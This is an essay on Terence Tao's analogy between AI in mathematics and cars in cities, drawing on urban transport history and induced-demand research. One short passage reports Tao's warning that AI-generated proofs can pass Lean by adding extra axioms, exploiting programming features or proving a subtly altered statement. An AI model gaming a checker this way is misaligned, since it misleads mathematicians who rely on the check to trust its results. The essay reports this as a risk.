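# Terence Tao's comparison of AI in mathematics to cars in cities

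## What Tao said about cars and mathematics

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao compared the effect of artificial intelligence on mathematics to the effect of cars on cities. Cars were faster than every earlier form of transport, but they clogged streets built for walkers, horses and carriages. Cities then built roads only for cars, which made long journeys quick but led to sprawl and congestion, and they were late to adopt planning and traffic laws. Tao thinks mathematics is at an early stage of a similar change. AI can produce proofs quickly, but journals, refereeing and the training of students are still designed for proofs that people produce slowly.

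Tao is a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) who works on number theory, combinatorics and analysis, among other fields. He won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2006. He is not sceptical of AI. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes the appeal of programs that check proofs, which let a group break a problem into small chunks, solve them one at a time and reassemble them with confidence in every piece. Tao has run such projects.

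### Proofs, referees and Lean

A proof is a chain of reasoning that starts from agreed assumptions, called axioms, and derives each step from earlier ones by the rules of logic. Mathematicians agree on whether a given proof works to a degree that few other disciplines match. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) attribute this to a doubter's ability, in principle, to ask for more detail until each step plainly applies an axiom or a rule. Their example is Edward Nelson's 2011 announcement, far outside the mainstream, that the Peano axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic, contradict themselves. The matter was settled when critics pointed out a subtle flaw and Nelson accepted it.

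Published proofs are much less detailed than that. The author sends a paper to a journal, and an editor asks a few specialists, the referees, to look for mistakes and judge whether the result is interesting enough to print. Papers in some fields now routinely exceed a hundred pages, and Klowden and Tao concede that referees do not always check such papers line by line, except for the most prominent results. Experienced readers rely instead on what the two call "smell", meaning whether the argument has a clear strategy, shows where the real difficulty lies, and resembles things that have worked before. A wrong sign somewhere usually doesn't ruin a proof with a sensible plan, and readers tend to notice that a proof is bad before they find the actual error.

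That shortcut fails with AI because a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns to produce text that resembles its training text. Its proofs can look flawless and still claim, in Klowden and Tao's example, that all odd numbers are prime. A referee who cannot trust the look of a proof has to read all of it. This is probably the clearest reason for the traffic jam in Tao's comparison, since an AI proof can need more checking than a human proof of the same length, and there are many more AI proofs.

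A proof assistant, a program such as Lean, can take over the line-by-line part of the work. It checks every step of a proof written in its own precise language. Asterisk's *Automating Math* contrasts it with a calculator, which can confirm that 2 + 2 = 4 but cannot confirm the proof that the square root of two is irrational. Translating an ordinary proof into such a language is called formalization, and Klowden and Tao estimate that it takes five to ten times as long as writing the ordinary proof.

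Some of that labour goes into facts that no human reader would question. Tao (2026) reported on Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians, that getting Lean to accept the value of ln 2 to six decimal places is "somewhat fiddly". His project ended up compiling a table of verified logarithms, much as people did in the seventeenth century. AI has also begun to do the translating, a process called autoformalization. In February 2026, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026), mathematicians working with Gauss, a model from the company Math, Inc., finished formally verifying the proofs that had won Maryna Viazovska a Fields Medal.

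In another post that month, Tao warned that an AI-generated proof can pass Lean's check by introducing extra axioms or exploiting the system's programming features. If the formal statement differs subtly from the intended one, the proof may also succeed on a technicality without establishing the intended result. Even a sound check shows only that the statement is true, not whether anyone understands why.

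### What AI could do in mathematics by March 2026

Tao's own opinion of AI had changed a good deal in eighteen months. Nicholson (2026) recalls in *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics*, an article on OpenAI's website, that in September 2024 Tao likened an OpenAI model to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". By March 2026 he was saying that AI "saves more time than it wastes". OpenAI has an obvious interest in the quotation, but the tasks behind it were modest. Tao used AI for literature searches, code, plots and routine calculations, and to find out quickly whether a wild idea was worth an afternoon's work.

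The public evidence came mostly from the Erdős problems site, a database and forum for about a thousand questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Tao counted nearly 50 problems newly marked as solved there over about two months in the winter, by people, AI or both together. In March, he estimated that AI working with little supervision had produced perhaps 20 or 30 solutions, which came from the many obscure questions that almost nobody had tried. It had not yet helped with the problems that specialists had worked on for decades.

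In March, Klowden and Tao wrote that deep conjectures were still beyond an AI working entirely alone. By October, Tao's assessment had changed. He wrote in his slides *Math 2.0* (2026) that anyone with enough computing power and a leading model could now solve many open problems that mathematicians had thought difficult, relatively quickly and increasingly often without any expertise. He added that most problems at the frontier remained unsolved. He calls the new condition "proof abundance", meaning that proofs are produced faster than people can check, explain and absorb them. The comparison with cars therefore dates from a time when AI was considerably less capable at mathematics, and anyone testing it should consider what AI can do now.

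### Three tellings

The earliest known version was a passing remark Tao made on 4 March 2026, at a one-day meeting that UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) held with OpenAI. IPAM's *Accelerating Math and Theoretical Physics with AI* (2026) lists a conversation there between Tao and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Tao said that fitting AI into existing ways of working was still a little awkward, and that he expected more from new ways of working designed around it. In OpenAI's transcript of the event, *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026), he says that "roads are still built for people on horses, and we now have automobiles". He allowed that not every change cities made for the car was good, but his remark was mainly in favour of building.

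Two weeks later, Tao set out the comparison with a different emphasis in a thread of five posts on Mathstodon. The opening post dates from 23:12 UTC on 18 March 2026, according to its ID number. In it, Tao compares both AI and formalization to cars and describes three stages of history: cars clogged old streets, new roads were built for cars alone, and those roads damaged "once-walkable communities". He concludes that neither making cars faster, more powerful or more fuel-efficient nor bulldozing the old roads was enough to solve these problems. He says cities needed planning, and social and legal rules about traffic, so that walkers and cars could "co-exist in a manner that retained the benefits of both".

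*Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, a news article in The Decoder, paraphrases the rest of the thread, in which Tao turns from cities to mathematics. According to the article, he likened journals, conferences, mentoring and citations to the narrow old streets, and compared trying to upgrade AI until it writes publishable papers to refitting cars for streets meant for people. He preferred building new infrastructure for machines alongside the infrastructure for humans, and suggested a discipline of "AI planning", modelled on urban planning. An unsigned summary on the developer news site daily.dev gives the same account. It adds that some people who replied to Tao disputed how far the analogy applies and wanted mathematicians to stick to formal analysis of AI rather than speculate about society.

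Tao made the comparison most fully in his keynote at Stanford. Stanford's *Future of Mathematics Symposium* (2026), the official programme, lists the talk as "New mathematical workflows", at 10:35 on Saturday 2 May. An anonymous transcript appeared online two days later. It seems reliable on substance, though slightly less so on exact wording. A reporter's account in The Stanford Daily, published within the week, quotes Tao's test for whether mathematicians have really absorbed a proof, which is whether "someone can give a talk about it and take questions". The transcript has the same sentence with slightly smoother grammar.

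In the transcript titled *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao describes the car as an analogy he had "been giving recently". By then he could point to congestion in mathematics, because about 20 AI-assisted solutions were waiting for someone to assess them on the Erdős problems site, where the queue used to hold one or two.

### Matching the parts

Taken together, the three tellings give most of the city a counterpart in mathematics.

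| In the city | In mathematics | Where the match comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, buses and trams | AI and formalization | Tao, opening post |
| Narrow old streets | Journals, conferences, mentoring and citations; also classes, textbooks and refereeing | The Decoder; Tao at Stanford |
| Pedestrians | People working out proofs for themselves | The Decoder |
| A single trip | Solving one problem | Tao at Stanford |
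| Traffic jam | AI proofs waiting for someone to check and explain them | Tao at Stanford |
| Freeways | Machine-friendly infrastructure, such as large problem sets with automatic checking | The Decoder; Tao at Stanford |
| Sprawl | A growing stock of true results that nobody can explain or use | Inferred; Tao names no counterpart |
| Traffic rules and car-free areas | Policies on where and how people may use AI | Tao at Stanford |
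| Urban planning | AI planning | The Decoder |

Two of these matches are loose, because formalization fits both the car and the road. In the opening post, Tao treats it as part of the car, but at Stanford he also treats Lean as relief for overworked referees, which makes it closer to a wider road. A proof assistant speeds up both the production and the checking of trustworthy proofs, so the bottleneck moves to the next step, where a person has to understand what the program has approved.

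The pedestrians and drivers in Tao's comparison are often the same people. Tao does the core of his own work with pen and paper and uses AI for the plots, the code and the bibliography. The limited street space corresponds to something Tao doesn't name in the comparison, the time of experts who can judge a proof. Human authors and AI users both need that time, and AI users can ask for far more of it in a week.

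### What people gain by proving things

Tao's comparison depends on a proof being more than a way to get from a question to an answer. A freeway might carry you there in a tenth of the time, but Tao points out that walking has side benefits. In The Decoder's paraphrase, people looking for a proof become more expert, learn the surrounding terrain, notice new directions and leave a record of instructive dead ends. An AI proof can go efficiently from hypothesis to result and leave all of this out. Such proofs often suit traditional journals badly because the expected story of how the author got there is almost entirely missing.

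Tao had made the point at UCLA in terms of goals. Someone who asks an AI for a proof may get only the proof, when they wanted people "to work hard, to fail, to find examples" and to share their partial results. (The OpenAI transcript attributes these words to the moderator, apparently by mistake, since they continue Tao's answer.) At Stanford he distinguished a project's explicit goal, the theorem, from its implicit goals, which include connecting the proof to past work, working out which technique overcomes which difficulty, finding the next questions, and helping the authors and their readers get better at solving problems. Nobody had needed to write the implicit goals down, because people usually achieve them in the course of proving the theorem.

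Tao's example of this loss is a correct ten-page proof for one of the Erdős problems, which Liam Price produced with a GPT model. One of its key lemmas is Mertens's theorem, a well-known result about prime numbers that a human author would have cited by name. The AI proved it from scratch without identifying it, so a reader gets the impression that a routine step is central to the argument.

Tao says better prompting can repair some of these faults, and it is easy to imagine an AI that recognises Mertens's theorem. But he tends to treat two kinds of loss as one. Missing citations, misplaced emphasis and the lack of a storyline are faults in the text, which a better model or a patient editor can correct afterwards. The other loss is that nobody acquired the skill, and revising the text can't change that. Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, conceded this at the same symposium. The Stanford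 Daily reports him saying that people might soon outsource thinking but that "you have to do the understanding for yourself".

Even so, people who use AI do not always lose the skill. In February, Tao wrote about Rado Kirov, who had been working through the exercises in Tao's analysis textbook in Lean. Kirov did them by hand for several months while teaching himself the language, then switched to Claude Code, an AI coding tool. With it he finished three sections in a weekend, with only a few hours of active work, and recorded the pitfalls he met. Tao took this as a sign that such tools, used in the right way, could deepen understanding. But this is one person's experience, and Kirov had already worked by hand for months. Whether students who use AI from the start learn as much is a harder question, and it matters more for the next generation.

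### Four claims inside one comparison

The image carries several claims at once, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

The claim that faster cars are not enough depends on what is in short supply. If it is expert attention, a model that produces proofs twice as fast adds to the queue of proofs waiting for experts. The claim would fail if AI became good at explaining and absorbing proofs as well as producing them, so it is the part of the comparison that technical progress is most likely to undermine.

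The view that nobody should bulldoze the old streets is mainly a value judgement. In his opening post, Tao says only that demolition is insufficient. He goes further in the later posts, where, by The Decoder's account, he wants the new infrastructure to complement human paths without replacing them, and where he wants to preserve the "walkable" nature of mathematics. Someone who thinks the point of mathematics is human understanding would hold this view however good AI became, but someone who cares only about theorems has little reason to agree.

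The claim that machines need roads of their own is about design, and it rests on a practical argument. At UCLA, Tao offered a rule of thumb: the amount of automation you can profitably use before the output turns to slop is roughly proportional to how strict your checking is. A traditional journal checks slowly and by hand, so it can handle little automation, while a set of problems whose answers Lean can test can handle a great deal. The proposal is therefore to concentrate heavy automation where results are easy to check.

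Mathematics will need rules for shared space because people will keep submitting AI-assisted papers to ordinary journals, whatever else anyone builds. The comparison with cars gives the least guidance here, because mathematics has no state to enforce its rules, only editors, societies and custom.

### Faster trips and a slower network

At Stanford Tao went further than he had in March. He said that better cars may fail to relieve congestion and can even make it worse, because the total capacity of the network may fall if people keep improving only the car. Getting one person from A to B as fast as possible is a different problem from moving a whole population. In mathematics, a single trip corresponds to solving one problem, which is what most AI work has aimed to do so far.

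The claim holds only if a gain on one problem can harm the field elsewhere. Tao describes one way this can happen, which he calls the incentive gap. Once someone has been credited with proving a result first, people lose the reward for explaining or tidying it. He imagines an AI that formalizes the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, as a million lines of tangled code. Everyone would then be certain that the theorem is true, but few would volunteer to write a version that people could learn from.

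A toy model that Tao posted in February gives another. People tend to assume that progress depends on the number of new ideas. He proposed that it depends instead on a product:

progress ∝ (number of good new ideas) × (signal-to-noise ratio of the idea pool)

Suppose, for illustration, that the ratio means good ideas per bad one. A field with 10 good ideas and 10 bad ones scores 10 × 1 = 10. If AI then adds 5 good ideas and 95 bad ones, the field has 50% more good ideas, but its score drops to 15 × (15/105), or about 2.1. On this reading, doubling the good ideas helps only if the bad ones less than quadruple. Tao calls the model a massive oversimplification, and it is too pessimistic for finished proofs, because Lean can filter out the false ones with little effort. It fits conjectures, definitions and strategies better, because nothing like Lean exists for those.

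At Stanford, Tao also added an area closed to cars to the comparison. "There are no cars in this room, and for good reason," he told the audience. He wanted mathematics clearly divided into parts with unrestricted AI, parts with some AI, and parts that are "pedestrian only". He could already point to a rough version of this division. The Erdős problems site welcomes certain kinds of AI contribution and has seen both solutions and congestion. MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, is much stricter and has seen little of either.

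### Cheap ideas, and a suggestion about coding

Tao made a related point in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, released within days of the thread. He said AI has "driven the cost of idea generation down to almost zero", much as the internet did for communication. He did not think this creates abundance by itself, because people can now generate thousands of theories for one scientific problem, and somebody has to find out which are any good. Scientists can argue about a single paper and reach a consensus in a few years, but that does not work for a thousand papers a day. Many journals already report a flood of AI-generated submissions.

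Tao was talking about science in general here, and his examples come from astronomy. Johannes Kepler found the laws of planetary motion after years of discarded guesses, and could do so only because Tycho Brahe had collected observations ten times more precise than any before. Johann Bode later fitted a simple pattern to the distances of the planets. Uranus and then the asteroid Ceres matched it, which caused excitement, but Neptune was found far from where the pattern predicted. Bode's idea took little work and agreed with all the data available at the time, but the match was a coincidence. Mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for new observations, but like other scientists they have to wait to learn which results are worth having. When Patel asked how to recognise an important idea, Tao's answer was largely "the test of time".

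The Decoder reported the interview alongside the thread and added that the analogy "could apply just as well to other fields, including coding". That suggestion is The Decoder's, not Tao's, and the article gives no argument for it. It is reasonable, though, since code reviewers also have limited time and programming tools now write code faster than anyone reads it.

Mathematicians could respond to AI in four ways that follow from the comparison. They could rely on better AI to check and explain what AI produces, build projects and libraries designed for machines, keep some parts of mathematics for people, or agree on common rules and perhaps set up bodies to plan them. Tao doubts that better AI will be enough by itself, and he wants some of each of the other three.

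## What cars did to cities, and how well the comparison fits

Urban research largely supports the first two stages of Tao's history, the clogged streets and the roads built for cars alone. The third, in which planning and traffic rules came only "belatedly", is harder to defend. American cities had strict rules for cars before most people owned one, and city planners designed modest urban freeways well before the huge ones were built. Groups with more money or better organisation defeated these early rules and plans.

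### How streets passed from walkers to cars

Brown, Morris and Taylor (2009), in *Paved with Good Intentions*, count 8,000 registered cars in the United States in 1900 and more than 22 million in 1930. Before cars came, people already walked in city streets, sold goods from pushcarts, crossed to reach streetcars and let their children play there. Norton (2007), in *Street Rivals*, shows that the law mostly favored these people. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles per hour, which removed much of the reason for owning a car. Most judges upheld the right to walk in the road, and juries tended to make the driver pay regardless of who had caused the accident.

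Norton estimates that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the decade before. About three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Floats in safety parades showed cars as demons. In Cincinnati in 1923, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a device that would shut off a car's engine at 25 miles per hour. Local car interests paid for a large "vote no" campaign, and voters rejected the plan by seven to one.

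After the fright, the car industry realized it had to change people's idea of what a street was for. It could use an existing word, "jaywalker". A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they were jaywalking, and San Francisco campaigners pulled pedestrians into mock outdoor courtrooms to lecture them in front of a crowd. After Cincinnati, the manufacturers' trade association set up an accident news service. Newspapers filled in its forms, and the association sent back statistics with its own conclusions about blame. Before the first forms came back, George Graham, the manufacturer behind the scheme, was already saying that pedestrians caused most accidents.

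Los Angeles turned the new idea into law. A traffic commission, whose president was Studebaker's top salesman in the region, hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft a code. It took effect in January 1925, kept downtown pedestrians to the crosswalks, and became a model for other cities. Pedestrians had ignored earlier rules like these. This time the local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while radio stations broadcast nightly talks on the new rules. Police then blew whistles at offenders so that passers-by would laugh at them, which worked better than fines.

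By 1930 most people accepted that streets were chiefly for motor traffic, although most city families still had no car. Norton (2008), in *Fighting Traffic*, argues that people had to accept this before engineers could rebuild the city. Other historians think that Americans simply preferred to drive. The Cincinnati result gives them some support, since even an expensive campaign doesn't easily explain a seven-to-one vote. Either way, people were arguing about the rules from the start. A mathematician persuaded by Norton would worry more about who writes the rules for AI than about whether they are written too late.

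### Freeways, and the planners who lost control of them

Planners were among the first to propose freeways, although Tao presents planning as the remedy for them. The early designs that Brown and colleagues describe typically had four lanes and a design speed of 45 miles per hour. They formed dense networks that would spread traffic out, and some had room for public transport down the middle.

Cities couldn't afford to build highways. Their property tax revenue fell by 72 percent during the 1930s, and revenue from the new petrol tax went to the states, whose highway engineers were used to rural roads and wanted fast routes with few exits. In 1956 Congress offered states nine federal dollars for every dollar they spent on interstate highways. It capped the mileage but not the cost, so states built a few enormous roads instead of many small ones. Federal officials had sketched the urban routes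 in eight months, partly to win the votes of city congressmen.

Ellis (2015) also distinguishes the highway engineers, who confidently led the construction, from the city planners, who thought more about how a city would change over decades. But many planners supported the highways. In Syracuse, according to ACCESS Magazine, every mayor and most of the planners and large employers backed the plan to build them through the city.

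Economists have a fair idea of how much of the sprawl the roads caused. Growing cities also build more roads, so a simple comparison confuses cause and effect. Baum-Snow (2007), in *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?*, avoided this problem by using a 1947 national highway plan meant to link distant cities and serve defence, not to help commuters. Some cities got more planned routes than others because they lay near more population centres. Using that difference across 139 metropolitan areas, he estimated that each new highway through a central city cut its population by about 18 percent. Central cities lost 17 percent of their people between 1950 and 1990, and he calculated that they would have grown by 8 percent without the interstates.

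Even so, highways explain only about a third of the shift in population from central cities to the rest of their metropolitan areas. Race, crime and schools also drove people out. Highways contributed both by making commuting faster and by making life worse for people who lived near them. In *Freeway Revolts!*, Brinkman and Lin (2022) fitted a model to Chicago and attributed a third of the freeways' effect on central-city decline to this lower quality of life, which resulted largely from freeways being barriers for the people beside them.

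Those people often had no car. *Interstates and the Cities* describes highway builders levelling central areas so that car owners from elsewhere could drive to and through the city. Protesters, first in San Francisco and then in many other cities, stopped some of the roads. Brown and colleagues think the programme ended more because the money ran out, since dozens of routes that local people wanted also went unbuilt.

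The terms of the funding shaped the freeways more than the planners' drawings did. Tao's comparison leaves this out, though it may be the most useful part of the story for mathematics. Anyone building mathematical infrastructure for AI will face a similar pressure because, as Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the AI industry has a financial interest in achievements that it can quote and benchmark. A count of solved problems is much easier to quote than a well-organised theory.

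*Traffic in Towns*, published in 1963 by a British government study group under the planner Colin Buchanan, came closer to the planning Tao has in mind. It proposed dividing towns into "environmental areas", where people could live, shop and walk in reasonable peace, with separate roads between them for through traffic. Each area had an environmental capacity, the amount of traffic it could take before noise, fumes and danger spoiled it. This was usually far below what the streets could physically carry.

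The idea applies well to mathematics, where a forum's volunteers will give up long before AI-generated proofs fill its server. Buchanan was blunter than Tao about what it takes to accommodate both walkers and cars. His group told towns that they would have to pay for very expensive rebuilding to increase car access without worsening the environment, or else keep some of the cars out.

### Why new roads fill up

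Many American officials took congestion as a sign that there weren't enough roads. But when new roads make driving quicker, people make trips they otherwise wouldn't have made, an effect called induced demand.

The economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner measured the effect in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), using data for 228 US metropolitan areas from 1983, 1993 and 2003. They compared the lane-kilometres of interstate highway in each area (a kilometre of four-lane road counts as four) with the vehicle-kilometres people drove on it. Governments tend to widen roads where they expect traffic, so Duranton and Turner needed variation in lane-kilometres that was unrelated to recent demand. They used the same 1947 plan as Baum-Snow, railway routes from 1898 and the routes of early exploring expeditions, all of which influenced where the interstates went.

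Their main estimate of the elasticity was 1.03, meaning that 10 percent more lanes led to about 10.3 percent more driving, so traffic per lane stayed roughly the same. The extra driving came from residents making more or longer trips, from more commercial traffic and from people moving to the area. Very little of it came from other roads nearby. Public transport didn't reduce driving either, presumably because other drivers fill the space left by people who switch to the bus.

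This means a free road in a busy city won't stay clear for long. The roads still have some value, since people presumably value the extra trips.

The equivalent number for mathematics would be the percentage rise in submissions that follows a 1 percent rise in refereeing capacity. If it is close to 1, recruiting more referees will produce more published papers without shortening the queue. The closest thing to evidence so far is Tao's contrast between the congested Erdős problems site and the stricter MathOverflow. The contrast is consistent with induced demand, but it covers only two websites, which also differ in other ways.

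### A new road that slows everyone down

Tao's claim that improving cars can lower the capacity of the whole network may remind mathematicians of Braess's paradox. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that opening a new road can make every driver's trip longer, even if the number of drivers stays the same.

In the standard example, 4,000 drivers go from a suburb to the city centre each morning by one of two routes. The northern route crosses a narrow bridge and then follows a wide highway. The southern route follows a second highway and then crosses a second narrow bridge. Each highway takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic, while a bridge that carries T drivers takes T/100 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so everyone spends 2,000/100 = 20 minutes on a bridge and 45 on a highway, or 65 minutes in all.

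The city then opens a short link, with no travel time, from the far end of the northern bridge to the near end of the southern one. The first driver to try it uses both bridges, skips both highways, and arrives in about 40 minutes. Once all 4,000 drivers do this, each bridge takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. Nobody can gain by going back, because either of the old routes would now take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

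| Situation | What the drivers do | Minutes per trip |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 2,000 take each route | 65 |
| Link opens | All 4,000 take both bridges | 80 |
| Link open, and better cars cut each highway to 30 minutes | 2,000 take both bridges, 1,000 take each old route | 60 |

This example supports Tao's general point that what is best for each traveller can be bad for the network, but not his statement about cars, because the harm comes from an added road. Better cars help, as the last row shows. If they cut the highway time to 30 minutes and leave the bridges as they are, some drivers return to the old routes and the trip drops from 80 minutes to 60.

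A comment by a reader named Marc in *Autonomous Cars and Induced Demand*, on a transport blog, comes closer to Tao's claim. Marc argues that every cheaper and easier way of getting around has led people to travel more, so self-driving cars may not end congestion either. His argument is plausible but only an opinion, and it would explain why better cars fail to help rather than why they do harm.

The history of the street gives Tao better support. A car takes up far more road per passenger than a full streetcar, so a street can carry fewer people once enough passengers have switched. Norton's book describes how making room for motorists made other ways of travelling worse, until people had almost no alternative to the car. The equivalent in mathematics would be AI-assisted papers taking up so much of referees' time that papers written without AI wait longer too. That could happen, but it depends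 on how journals allocate referees, and better AI models don't make it inevitable.

### What relieved congestion

The most reliable remedy has been to charge drivers for using crowded roads. Stockholm tried this in the first half of 2006, and traffic into and out of the centre fell by about a fifth. Traffic rose when the trial ended and fell again when the city made the charge permanent in 2007, so the charge almost certainly caused the reductions.

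London began charging drivers £5 a day to enter its centre in February 2003. Transport for London measured about 30 percent less congestion in the first year. By 2008 delays had returned to roughly their old level, although fewer cars were entering the zone. The agency attributed the delays to roadworks and to street space it had given to buses, cyclists and pedestrians. New York followed in January 2025 with a peak charge of $9 for most cars entering Manhattan south of 60th Street. After a year, the transit authority reported that about 27 million fewer vehicles had entered the zone than expected without the charge, a drop of 11 percent.

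Taking road space away from cars can also work, and not all the displaced traffic moves to nearby streets. In *Disappearing Traffic?*, Cairns, Atkins and Goodwin (2002) collected more than 70 cases in which a city closed a road to cars or narrowed it. In half of them, at least 11 percent of the traffic that had used the road disappeared from the surrounding area too. People changed their route, timing or means of transport, or stayed at home.

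So planning helped most where it limited how many cars could use a scarce space, which is more specific than Tao's call for planning and rules. A toll in mathematics probably shouldn't be money, since an AI company could pay any fee that a graduate student could. In his 2026 essay, Tao turns his test of whether someone can give a talk on a proof into a condition for publishing it. That would work rather like a toll, because authors would have to spend their own time in return for the time they ask of others.

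### Where mathematics differs from a street

Daily.dev reports that some replies to Tao's thread called for formal analysis. That seems unfair to this comparison in particular, because transport research has theorems and measured elasticities, and it gives mathematicians definite things to look for. The doubts about how far the analogy goes are better founded.

Expert attention is scarce in mathematics, as space is on city streets, but the two differ in important ways. Mathematicians can decline to referee a paper, a power that pedestrians never had over cars. But the comparison understates the problem in one respect, because relying on AI might reduce the supply of experts, whereas driving doesn't reduce the supply of streets. People learn to judge proofs largely by struggling to find their own. If students stop doing that, there will be fewer referees in twenty years, however well the journals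 manage their queues.

The comparison also understates what mathematicians who work by hand could lose. A walk to the shops is just as enjoyable after someone else has driven there, but mathematicians get most of their credit for being first, so an AI proof can take away much of the reward for spending three years on the same problem. Changing what mathematicians reward could fix this. Unlike cars, AI doesn't physically endanger people who would rather do without it. Norton thinks that danger was drivers' most persuasive claim to the road.

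Unlike a faster car, AI may be able to relieve the congestion it causes. If it learns to explain, it could take a million lines of formal proof and teach a person the main idea.

In Tao's comparison, AI models are the cars. The leading models belong to companies, and Tao complains that the inner workings of such models are a corporate secret. But cars were always private property too, so ownership of the models is not an obvious difference between the two cases. Cities could regulate cars because they owned the roads. In 1913 a Chicago judge told a motorist that the streets "belong to the city, not to the automobilists". Mathematics has no equivalent owner, because its journals, libraries and websites are run by many different organizations. Mathematicians would be in a much weaker position if AI companies came to own this infrastructure too.

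AI is also changing mathematics faster than cars changed cities. Americans argued over their streets for about twenty years before settling the matter, and another quarter of a century passed before the interstates. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) describes putting off a blog post about AI because major developments kept happening first. One week it was the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and the next it was an AI-assisted solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which carried a million-dollar prize. Buchanan's group could spend years studying traffic without cars changing much, but a committee on AI in mathematics can't count on the technology staying the same while it works.

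### Other precedents, and what each would recommend

The choice of comparison affects which response seems natural. Comparing AI to cars suggests zoning and tolls. Tao has also used several other comparisons, and they don't all suggest the same response.

In his 2026 essay, Tao compares the effect of AI on mathematics to the crisis in the foundations of mathematics, which lasted from about 1900 to 1930. Mathematicians had worked for centuries without saying exactly what a set or a proof was. Then Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the informal theory of sets, and they had to write the rules down. The resulting foundations have survived a century of testing, and programs like Lean can check proofs against them. Tao thinks AI is now putting the same kind of strain on the field's unwritten values, such as what counts as a contribution and who deserves credit, and that mathematicians should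 write those down too.

This is an attractive precedent for mathematicians because it ended well and they did it themselves. I suspect that is also its weakness.

Anyone could check whether a new set of axioms avoided Russell's contradiction, but no proof can show how much credit an explanation deserves. Companies also sell AI, whereas nobody had a commercial interest in Russell's paradox in 1901.

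Klowden and Tao offer four more comparisons. In one, they compare the cost of building AI to that of the American railroads of the late nineteenth century, when companies had to lay thousands of miles of track before the first train earned anything. The investors then fought to capture land and other scarce resources, and great inequality followed. This comparison covers ownership, which the car comparison mostly ignores, and it leads Klowden and Tao to favour publicly funded models that any researcher can use, but it is of little help in understanding a backlog of unread proofs.

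Their second example is early aviation, which was extremely dangerous and became the safest way to travel long distances. The response in this case is training, regulation and agreed good practice, which suits errors in proofs quite well but not the loss of skill. A plane crash is obvious and gets investigated, but people may not notice for years that a generation of students never learned to find a proof.

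Wikipedia is the mildest of the four. Students copied from it, teachers banned it, and after some years most academics settled on using it as a starting point and checking the sources. The lesson would be to let sensible habits develop, with some guidance. But Wikipedia never produced more than teachers could read, and they could fairly easily catch a student who copied an article.

Chess shows that people may keep doing something after machines surpass them at it. No grandmaster has matched the best engines for decades, yet the game is thriving, and players train with engines and invent contests that allow different amounts of computer help. Chess is the best precedent for Tao's pedestrian areas, but the comparison is limited because a chess game is worth playing even if nobody uses the result. Physicists and engineers need theorems, and they won't wait for a person to prove one by hand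 if a machine already has.

Jeremy Avigad, who works on logic and formal proof, looks to the nineteenth century instead. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, opens with the philosopher Howard Stein's description of that period as a "second birth" of the subject. Avigad advises mathematicians to solve harder problems and think bigger thoughts. His example is Bernhard Riemann, who offered his adviser three lecture topics in 1853 and had to speak on the one he had prepared least. The lecture changed geometry, and decades later Einstein's general relativity depended on it. Avigad argues that no system that trains an AI by rewarding successful proofs could have accounted for the value of Riemann's choices, because the benefits were too scattered and took too long to arrive.

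Of these precedents, Avigad's offers mathematicians the most hopeful role and is the only one that includes guidance on what mathematics to do. It also depends the most on what AI can't yet do, and he concedes that AI may come up with ideas like Riemann's in the near future. The car comparison is better on the narrower question of how people and machines should share limited expert time. It would still apply if AI began to have such ideas, since somebody would have to work out which of them were good.

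## Whether better AI would clear the backlog by itself

AI might also do that sorting. If one model can find a proof, a later one may be able to check it, explain it, connect it to earlier work and identify which parts are worth reading. The backlog of unread proofs would then be temporary, and mathematicians could leave their journals and habits mostly unchanged. Few people argue all of this, but several well-informed people argue parts of it.

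### The case for waiting

Mark Chen of OpenAI measures progress by how long people can trust a model to work alone. In March he said it had been minutes a year earlier, and he expected it to reach several days within another year. In OpenAI's transcript he also describes tools that could help with explanation. One is a "global library", an AI agent that stores what mathematicians know and connects results for anyone who asks, and another is a tutor that judges how much its student is taking in. He also mentions debate, a technique from AI safety research, as a way for people to question an argument and grasp its outline when they have no formal check. Chen didn't present any of this as a way to clear the backlog, but such tools would do much of what referees and textbooks do now.

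In *Math after AI*, published on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that abstraction could let people keep pace with AI's discoveries. General relativity and quantum mechanics rest on centuries of work, yet universities teach them to undergraduates, whose brains are much like those of prehistoric people. Barak expects AI to compress its findings in the same way. He accepts that people may then skip some steps of a proof, just as nobody today checks by hand that a program multiplied two large numbers correctly. But he doesn't want to leave research to machines, because the benefits of curiosity-driven science are unpredictable and slow to arrive, so nobody could soon confirm that an artificial community of scholars was doing the job as well as people do.

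Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, supports only one premise of the case. In *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) sees no reason for people to repeat by hand what an AI does more reliably, even when the task is proving a guarantee. He imagines an AI that designs a one-terawatt fusion plant on principles no human had thought of. A theorem about the plant's safety holds only inside a mathematical model of the plant, so somebody has to judge whether the model fits the real plant. Sahai therefore wants many more mathematicians, in groups that might spend a term or a year on one set of AI ideas, with AI helping them. He considers the objection that AI will make each person so productive that fewer are needed, and answers that human biology limits how fast anyone can understand.

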